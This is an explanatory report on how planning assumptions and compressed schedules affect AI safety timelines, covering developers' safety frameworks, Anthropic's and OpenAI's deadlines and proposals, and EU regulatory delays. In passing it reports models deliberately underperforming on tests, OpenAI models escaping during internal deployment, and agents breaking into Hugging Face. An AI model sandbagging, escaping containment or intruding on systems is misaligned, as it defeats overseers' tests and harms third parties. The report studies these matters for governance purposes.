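# How Planning Assumptions and Compressed Schedules Affect Safety Timelines in AI Development

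## What a safety timeline is and how a plan can fail

A safety timeline is the planned sequence and dates of the safety work on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The work includes capability evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities), safeguards, security against theft and intrusion, and outside review. Companies draw up safety timelines for their own models, but legislators and regulators set some of the dates.

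This report mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Several publish a safety framework, a policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Developers have to plan for enough time to do what the framework requires, and every plan makes assumptions, such as how long training will last, what a competitor will do next spring, and whether a law will be in force by autumn. A plan can fail because one of these assumptions is wrong, or because the time for safety work shrinks while the launch date stays fixed.

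### The making of a model, and where the safety work falls

A developer collects and cleans data, then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound so that it learns general patterns. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by international experts. Security work has to start during pretraining because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model) can be stolen as soon as they exist.

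Much of the other safety work at this point is forecasting. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff write down their expectations for a new model, including its abilities, computing needs and planned deployment. They then pick a "reference class" of comparable models, compare the new model with that class throughout development, and use its performance to trigger further tests. If the new model turns out much more capable than its reference class, the company may have prepared tests and safeguards for the wrong model.

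Post-training refines the pretrained model. Developers give it selected examples to imitate and use reinforcement learning (RL) to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. They typically alternate between training and tests until the results meet their specification, so the end date is hard to predict. Capability evaluations become informative at about this stage. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify capabilities beforehand, such as the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon, and then check whether the model has any of them.

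Meta typically tests a version of the model without safety measures to find the underlying risk. The result determines which safeguards the model needs, and the company must then build them and check that they are adequate, so a late evaluation delays the safeguards too.

Some safety work now happens during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation of training systems, automated monitoring of what models do, and a demand for evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and acknowledged that the new security standards had delayed its research. A planner who treats training time as fixed and assumes safety work comes afterwards will overlook these demands on computing power and time.

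Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often comes before release. Employees may give the model access to the wider internet and the company's chat channels and code, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Harm can start at this stage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed within a week in July 2026, both involving models that had never been available to the public. Outside safety tests may come only after broad internal deployment. When the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked companies about the order in *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), their answers included "before", "partial" and "after". A company that answered "after" could still truthfully say that outsiders had tested its model before release.

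Outside testers usually work on checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of a model still in development. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some testers received versions with fewer safeguards and several could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Agreements from November 2026, which ITPro covered in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, extend this access to models during training.

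Someone then has to decide whether to go ahead. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The reviewers may work from a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Monitoring and updates continue after release.

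### Deadlines, assumptions and slack

A date-based deadline is set by the calendar. For example, Transformer reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers to have third parties audit whether they follow their own safety plans. Some of these deadlines recur. California's law SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

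A condition-based deadline requires safety work to be finished before a stated step, whenever that step comes. Under the OpenAI framework, if a model reaches the "High" capability level, the company must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying it. At the higher "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

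A deadline set as a date can fail because the date arrives whether or not anyone has finished the work, and a powerful model may arrive before then. If the deadline is a condition, it moves with the work, but someone must judge whether the developer has met it, and "sufficiently minimised" leaves much of that judgement to a company with a product waiting for release. A condition also limits only the step it applies to, so a condition on public release does not restrict internal use. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted a condition that applied much earlier, during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

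The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before the decision to release or use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help from developers' and testers' documents, gives these dates. Four weeks is 20 working days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most serious risks. Testing can take less time than the window allows, however. METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it gave preliminary results on 1 August.

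A planning assumption is anything planners treat as true when they make a plan. A developer might schedule its new safeguards for October because it expects no rival to release a comparable model before then. Assumptions about rivals often concern the lead, which is the amount of time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. Some developers write assumptions about rivals into their policies through a rival-adjustment clause, which lets them relax a safeguard or commitment in response to what competitors do.

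A brittle plan has no fallback, so it fails outright when one of its assumptions proves false. For example, a company's plan is brittle if it relies on a single laboratory for its biological tests and has no alternative when that laboratory is busy. Slack is unassigned time in the schedule that can absorb a delay, such as two empty weeks between training and testing. A compressed schedule allows less time for the same work than was planned or is usual.

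### An invented schedule

Suppose a company has fixed a model's release for week 20. It expects training to end in week 12, which leaves eight weeks for testing. Pretraining runs two weeks over, later training adds another two, and a security upgrade adds one more. Training ends in week 17, which leaves three weeks for testing.

None of these delays had anything to do with testing, but all of them shorten it. If *D* is the total delay in weeks, the testing window is 20 − (12 + *D*), or 8 − *D*. The same is true of any task scheduled last before a fixed date, provided that the tasks follow one another, nobody shortens the earlier ones, and the schedule has no slack. Here, a five-week delay lengthened training by about 42%, from 12 weeks to 17, and cut testing by 62.5%, from eight weeks to three.

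The loss of useful testing is even larger. Suppose the evaluators need a week to set up their equipment and a week to write up their findings, however long the window. The original plan gave them six weeks for testing, and now they have one. If they find a dangerous ability in that week, they report it as the release date arrives, with no time left to build and test a safeguard.

The company could have planned differently. The table compares the original plan with three outcomes, all with the same five-week delay in training.

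| | Original plan | Fixed date, no slack | Fixed date, four weeks of slack | Release tied to eight weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Week 12 | Week 17 | Week 17 | Week 17 |
| Testing window | 8 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Release | Week 20 | Week 20 | Week 24 | Week 25 |

If training ends on time, slack still delays the release by four weeks unless the company decides to release early, while the condition adds no delay. However, the condition leaves the marketing department without a firm date, and it protects testing only if managers still follow it in week 20.

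Another remedy is to begin testing during training, which recovers some of the lost time. But miclchen cautions that the checkpoint evaluators receive may differ meaningfully from the model released to the public, so some of the early work may need repeating on the final version.

### An invented plan with five assumptions

Now suppose a safety plan works only if five things hold: training ends on time, an outside laboratory has staff free, new monitoring software works, no rival releases first, and the law stays as it is. Each is 80% likely, and each is independent of the others. The chance that all five hold is

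0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So the plan will fail about two times in three, even though each of its assumptions is likely. For the plan to have an 80% chance of succeeding, each assumption would have to be about 96% likely.

Fallbacks make a plan considerably more likely to succeed. If every assumption has a backup that works half the time when needed, each part of the plan holds with probability 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, and the plan succeeds about 59% of the time. If the plan can instead survive the failure of any one assumption, it succeeds about 74% of the time.

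The five assumptions are probably not independent. A rival's early release might fill the outside laboratory with the rival's testing work and might also lead managers to hurry their engineers. If the assumptions always held or failed together, the plan would succeed 80% of the time. If exactly one failed every time, and each was equally likely to be the one, the plan would never succeed, even though each assumption would still be 80% likely to hold.

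A case in between is more realistic. Suppose a single shock, with a probability of 10%, would knock out all five assumptions at once. Without the shock, they are independent and each holds with probability 8/9, so each is still 80% likely overall. The plan now succeeds about 50% of the time, up from 33%. But the chance that all five fail together has risen from about 0.03% to just over 10%, and a backup for one assumption is of little use when that happens.

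The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* describes defence in depth, a strategy in which developers combine safeguards during training, at deployment and afterwards so that one failure does less damage. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI similarly concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) alone. Extra layers add less protection if one event could defeat several of them.

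### Kinds of evidence and their limits

Published commitments and laws are the easiest evidence to find, and they show what somebody intended. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares developers' policies, calls several of their provisions "intentions", including those on oversight. The wording of a commitment can also leave the timing open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for evaluation frequency because it promised only that the company would typically repeat evaluations as a model "nears or completes training".

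Release dates and incident reports are more direct evidence of what happened, but they cover only what is public. Miclchen's list includes only models whose testing time was disclosed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know particularly little about models used internally.

Testimony is selective because the people who know most are rarely free to tell all of it. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, outside testers needed the company's written approval before publishing research. Apollo Research, one of the groups with access under the November 2026 agreements, has more freedom. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, according to the terms quoted in the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees' conversations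 unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Critics are also selective, and their claims may come from one side of a dispute. ITPro reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety.

The results of formal models depend on their premises. In the five-assumption example, dropping the independence assumption alone changed the answer from 33% to anything between zero and 80%. Experiments and statistics from other fields use real measurements, but of different kinds of work. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

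The outcomes of historical cases are known and often well documented, but people usually choose these cases because something went wrong. An investigator who starts from a disaster and finds a shortened schedule behind it learns from one case how haste can do harm, but does not learn how many shortened schedules ended without harm.

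## The safety deadlines AI developers have set themselves, and what became of them

OpenAI set one of the earliest and most ambitious safety deadlines. In July 2023 it formed a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI did this because it thought such systems might arrive within the decade, while existing safety methods relied on humans being able to supervise the model.

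The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never supplied the share it had promised.

The four years would have ended in July 2027, so the plan failed long before its deadline. The plan was fragile because it depended on one team and its budget. The promise of computing power was also smaller than it sounded. A fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the team's share would be 2% of the new total. Outsiders could not check the company's total or the team's share.

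### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had developed strong enough safety measures. Under the policy, Anthropic would also test for those capabilities at least every three months, and whenever effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold.

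In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one risked rushed, lower-quality testing. It also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some lapses, which it judged had posed minimal risk. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests hadn't used standard techniques that might have improved the model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

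The three days matter little, but the weaker tests are more serious because a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability can miss a dangerous one. More time between tests may improve them, but it also lets a model change for longer before anyone tests it again, and a fixed interval covers more change as development speeds up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six months between tests covers about as much progress as a year did before.

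The 2024 revision changed the condition too. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay critical of Anthropic, describes a move from numerical thresholds to more qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak". Qualitative thresholds are harder for outsiders to check, though they can be more sensible than numbers chosen too early.

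Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a test of this condition in February 2025. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet close to release, members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. The policy required stronger security and blocks on dangerous answers if the model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. If Anthropic could not put these protections in place at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

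Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released the model less than a week late. Anthropic therefore kept to its condition under commercial pressure, but it is unclear what it would have done if the model had needed two months of new safeguards.

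### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each framework was meant to state in advance which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests the deadline had some effect. Others missed it, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

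xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the date with a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months. That period ended in May, and the revised version appeared in August.

Anyone could check whether a company met this deadline, because it required a public document by a publicly known date. But the check covered only whether the document existed, so a company could pass with a framework that committed it to very little.

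### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic rewrote its policy again on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 removed the earlier pledge to pause and introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but nonbinding, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The new version also provides for regular Risk Reports and, in certain cases, outside expert review of the company's work.

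The change matters most when work runs late. Under the first policy, unfinished safeguards were supposed to delay a release. A nonbinding goal does not require a delay, even if it has a date. But when no product is waiting for the work, staff have less reason to declare it finished before it is, and a company can set itself harder goals.

Outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of its progress. The company's first Risk Report under the new version assesses how far its systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and the protections in place. Anthropic published it with at least one appendix redacted. Amodei has acknowledged the weakness of such reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

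### OpenAI's proposed conditions

OpenAI's call for a safety case before any further frontier reinforcement learning came on 28 September 2026. Eight weeks later the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a condition that would cover the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A token is a word or part of a word. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the log-perplexity is

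*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text. The better the predictions, the lower the score. If the logarithm is a natural one, a score of 0.99 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.70 the number falls to 2.0.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the figures OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use written reasoning productively. OpenAI saw what it called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

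He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He also wanted developers to agree how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses them. He made these proposals because he thinks AI-driven research could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve fast enough to keep up.

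A limit of this kind is practical because developers can follow the score while a model trains, whereas they often discover its abilities only afterwards. It also has several weaknesses, some of which Pachocki listed himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could respect the limit and still build a much more capable model through later training. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September would cover part of that gap, since they apply to reinforcement learning.

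Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised the further problem that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.64 and appears to have passed the 0.68 mark. Developers could avoid this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

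Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. On 30 November OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy, stating that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It wanted the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it still gave no number for that threshold.

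OpenAI published its own scores over time, which gave outsiders something to examine. Pachocki acknowledged that this also helps competitors see where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

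### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic had begun to do voluntarily.

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its main reason, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, was to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches human values and intentions). If the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, it will extend the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

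The timing makes sense for security work, since adding protection partway through a training run leaves the early weights exposed. Anthropic has reassigned dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters.

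Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei said the extra time had helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure indicates a lot of work, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

The second step is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for alignment, security and safety work. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. He called the rule an experiment and said Anthropic may lengthen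 the wait. The law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Fourteen days contain ten working days, half the testing window that the European Union's code treats as a minimum for most serious risks. The start of the period is also open to interpretation, because Anthropic has to decide which version of a model counts as finished and whether that model advances the frontier. It must then separate capabilities research from safety research, although some work, such as a tool for finding faults in code, could serve both.

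In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, estimated how much each step would slow AI progress. In his group's model, if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

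These estimates measure only lost progress in capabilities, and Anthropic wanted more than that from the delay. Its security staff still get the full six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it, but Lifland's estimate implies that a six-week delay would shorten that lead by far less than six weeks.

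Others found the steps far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argued that the driver needs to stop, while Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposed for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

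### Whether anyone could check the delay

The technology blog Tech Trenches objected instead that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see when pretraining started. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough. A company could therefore announce a delay from a date it had never seriously planned to meet, or end the delay whenever it liked, without the public knowing.

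The announced dates are vague. A move from November to January could be a delay of anywhere from about one month to three, and "at least six weeks" rules out only the shortest of these. Anthropic has not published a test for the progress it wants to see by January.

The company's share prospectus answers part of the objection. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, five weeks before the essay, ahead of a planned public share sale. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the risk section disclosed a delay in pretraining a new frontier base model, to guard against the theft of weights and intellectual property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month. These descriptions fit the delay in the essay, and Tech Trenches treats them as the same delay.

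Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence that the company had decided on a delay by late October and did not invent it for the essay. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and Anthropic had little reason to boast there, since it was warning investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Even Tech Trenches accepts on this basis that Anthropic did move something. The filing does not establish the original date or give criteria for ending the delay. Reports of the filing mention security but not alignment, which Amodei later gave as a second reason.

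The prospectus gives less support to the 14-day wait. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would take further steps to pace development only if the whole industry did. On that reading, the wait was a change of position within five weeks. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, which gives it a strong reason to keep any wait short.

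Outside evaluators could in principle answer the questions the prospectus leaves open. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, including when the company filed. But in its published findings, METR covers the speed of development and does not certify a training schedule, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz argues that evaluators at the leading companies have not received the employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

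Checking would not be difficult for someone with that access. A large training run leaves records of when it began, and a company can log which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that the essay suggests an evaluator could judge what counts as safety research, but that it does not assign anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

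Critics also questioned the motive. Anthropic released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. Tech Trenches describes a pattern of AI warnings coinciding with launches and fundraising, though its author admits he cannot prove anyone planned it. Anthropic has, however, accepted some commercial cost. It has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

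### Dates and conditions compared

The table sets out the commitments and proposals in order, as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Commitment or proposal | Date or condition | Stated reason | Outcome | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, July 2023 | Date: solve the main problems by July 2027 | Humans may be unable to supervise much smarter systems | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | The team's end, yes; its computing power, no |
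| Anthropic's evaluation interval, September 2023 | Date: test at least every three months | Catch new dangerous abilities early | One set of tests ran three days late; Anthropic changed the interval to six months | Only through Anthropic's own review |
| Anthropic's release policy, September 2023 | Condition: safeguards before release | Prevent catastrophic misuse | Delayed one model by almost a week in 2025; Anthropic revised the thresholds in 2024 and dropped the pause pledge in 2026 | The wording, yes; the test results, only in part |
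| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Date: publish a framework by February 2025 | Make companies define intolerable risks in advance | Most large developers met it; some signatories did not | Yes |
| xAI's revised framework, February 2025 | Date: publish within three months | Replace a draft | About three months late | Yes |
| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, February 2026 | Dated goals, nonbinding | Set ambitious aims for safety work | A missed goal blocks no training or release | Mainly through Anthropic's reports |
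| OpenAI's proposal on safety cases, September 2026 | Condition: safety case before further frontier reinforcement learning | Show that training is safe before it continues | OpenAI restated the principle more broadly in November | Depends on who reviews the safety case |
| Pachocki's common limits, November 2026 | Condition: better monitoring before a threshold | Pretraining may advance faster than monitoring | No first limit yet | OpenAI's published scores only |
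| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Date with a condition: January, if progress is satisfactory | Security of weights, and alignment | Still running | The prospectus confirms a delay, but not its dates or criteria |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Condition: 14 days before use in capabilities research | Slow recursive self-improvement | Newly adopted as an experiment | No published check |

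Anthropic was three days late with a set of tests, and xAI was about three months late with its framework. Delays can't be measured this way for commitments that depend on conditions, because such commitments have no date to miss. Companies changed the terms of those commitments instead. Anthropic replaced numerical thresholds with qualitative ones and later removed its pledge to pause, and after each change it could comply fully with a policy that required less. Counting only broken promises would leave these changes out. Companies can also loosen deadlines in this way, as the change from three months to six shows.

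When the conditions applied, they protected safety work better than the deadline did. The rule on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave testers almost a week more than the release plan had allowed, while the Superalignment deadline did not protect the team's computing power or keep the team together. These are only two cases, a short delay and a failed team, so they are weak evidence that conditions work better in general.

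How easily outsiders could check a deadline depended more on what the company had to produce than on whether the deadline was a date or a condition. The Seoul deadline and xAI's were easy to check because both required a public document. Superalignment also had a date, but no outsider could measure its computing power or its progress towards a solution. A condition could be as easy to check as the Seoul deadline if the developer said in advance what it would measure and what result it required, and let someone else publish the result. OpenAI has come closest by naming a measurement and publishing its own scores, but it has not yet named a result that would make it stop.

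## How regulators set safety deadlines, and why the dates have moved

Some legal safety deadlines have moved, even though they should be harder to change than a company's own. A company can rewrite its deadlines without asking anyone, while a legislature has to publicly pass another law. The European Union postponed some of the main duties in its AI law six days before they were due to begin, and the US government cut a proposed review period by two-thirds before adopting it.

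Legal deadlines for AI take three forms. The first is the start date, when duties begin for everyone the law covers. The period between signing and the start date gives developers time to prepare. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, in June 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect just over a year later, on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, but the state's audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028.

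A review period gives a government or an outside tester a set number of days with a model before release, starting whenever the model is ready. The rules also have to specify what happens if the reviewers don't finish in time.

Some duties recur at fixed intervals, such as annual audits and California's quarterly reports on internal use. As with Anthropic's own tests, each interval covers more development as the pace increases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. An annual audit would therefore have covered about two releases in 2023 and would cover about seven now.

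### The European Union's staggered dates

The EU's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, came first. Duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, followed a year after the law took effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those duties until a year after that.

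The largest group of duties concerns "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment | Delay |
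|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Enforcement for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Both sets of duties depended on documents that did not exist when the law passed. For general-purpose models, this was a code of practice, a voluntary guide that companies can use to show they comply. The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. The duties still began on 2 August, so companies had 23 days to study the final code instead of 92.

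This is a compressed schedule like the one in the invented example, where a late first step leaves less time for the last. It did less harm than it might have because companies had a year to catch up before enforcement began. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if nobody finished the code.

The missing documents for high-risk systems were technical standards. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how to measure accuracy and what to record. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

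The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that date and were still drafting in November. The original plan left 15 months between the standards and the first high-risk duties, but little of that time was slack because companies needed it to redesign and test their products against the standards.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would begin six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states kept the two final dates but dropped the requirement for the Commission's confirmation. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI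 Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Commission argued that without a delay, companies would face high costs and legal uncertainty, since they would have to guess what the law required and might have to redo the work once the standards appeared. Small companies had the most to lose because they have fewer lawyers to interpret the law. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

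Opponents replied that people would go without protection in the meantime. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the wider package a major rollback. The delay may also have a lasting effect. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start lets more systems qualify. Companies that prepared on time have also paid for work that their slower competitors can put off.

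The case for some delay was strong by the summer of 2026, when companies were days away from duties that nobody had fully explained. It was weaker earlier, because the Act allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards were late. The new fixed dates depend on the same assumption as the old ones, that the standards will be ready in time. The Commission's condition would have started the duties sooner if the standards were early, but its final dates would also have applied even if the standards weren't ready.

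The postponement affects frontier developers less than its size suggests, because their main duties under the Act are the general-purpose model duties, whose deadlines did not move.

### Whether regulation has delayed AI releases

A common argument for lighter rules is that strict ones keep new models out of Europe. GovAI, an AI governance research group, examined this claim in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, using data on 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

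They found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, a total of 68 cases. Since 11% of 375 releases is about 41 and 7% is about 26, the total seems to count each market separately, so a model delayed or withheld in both would count twice.

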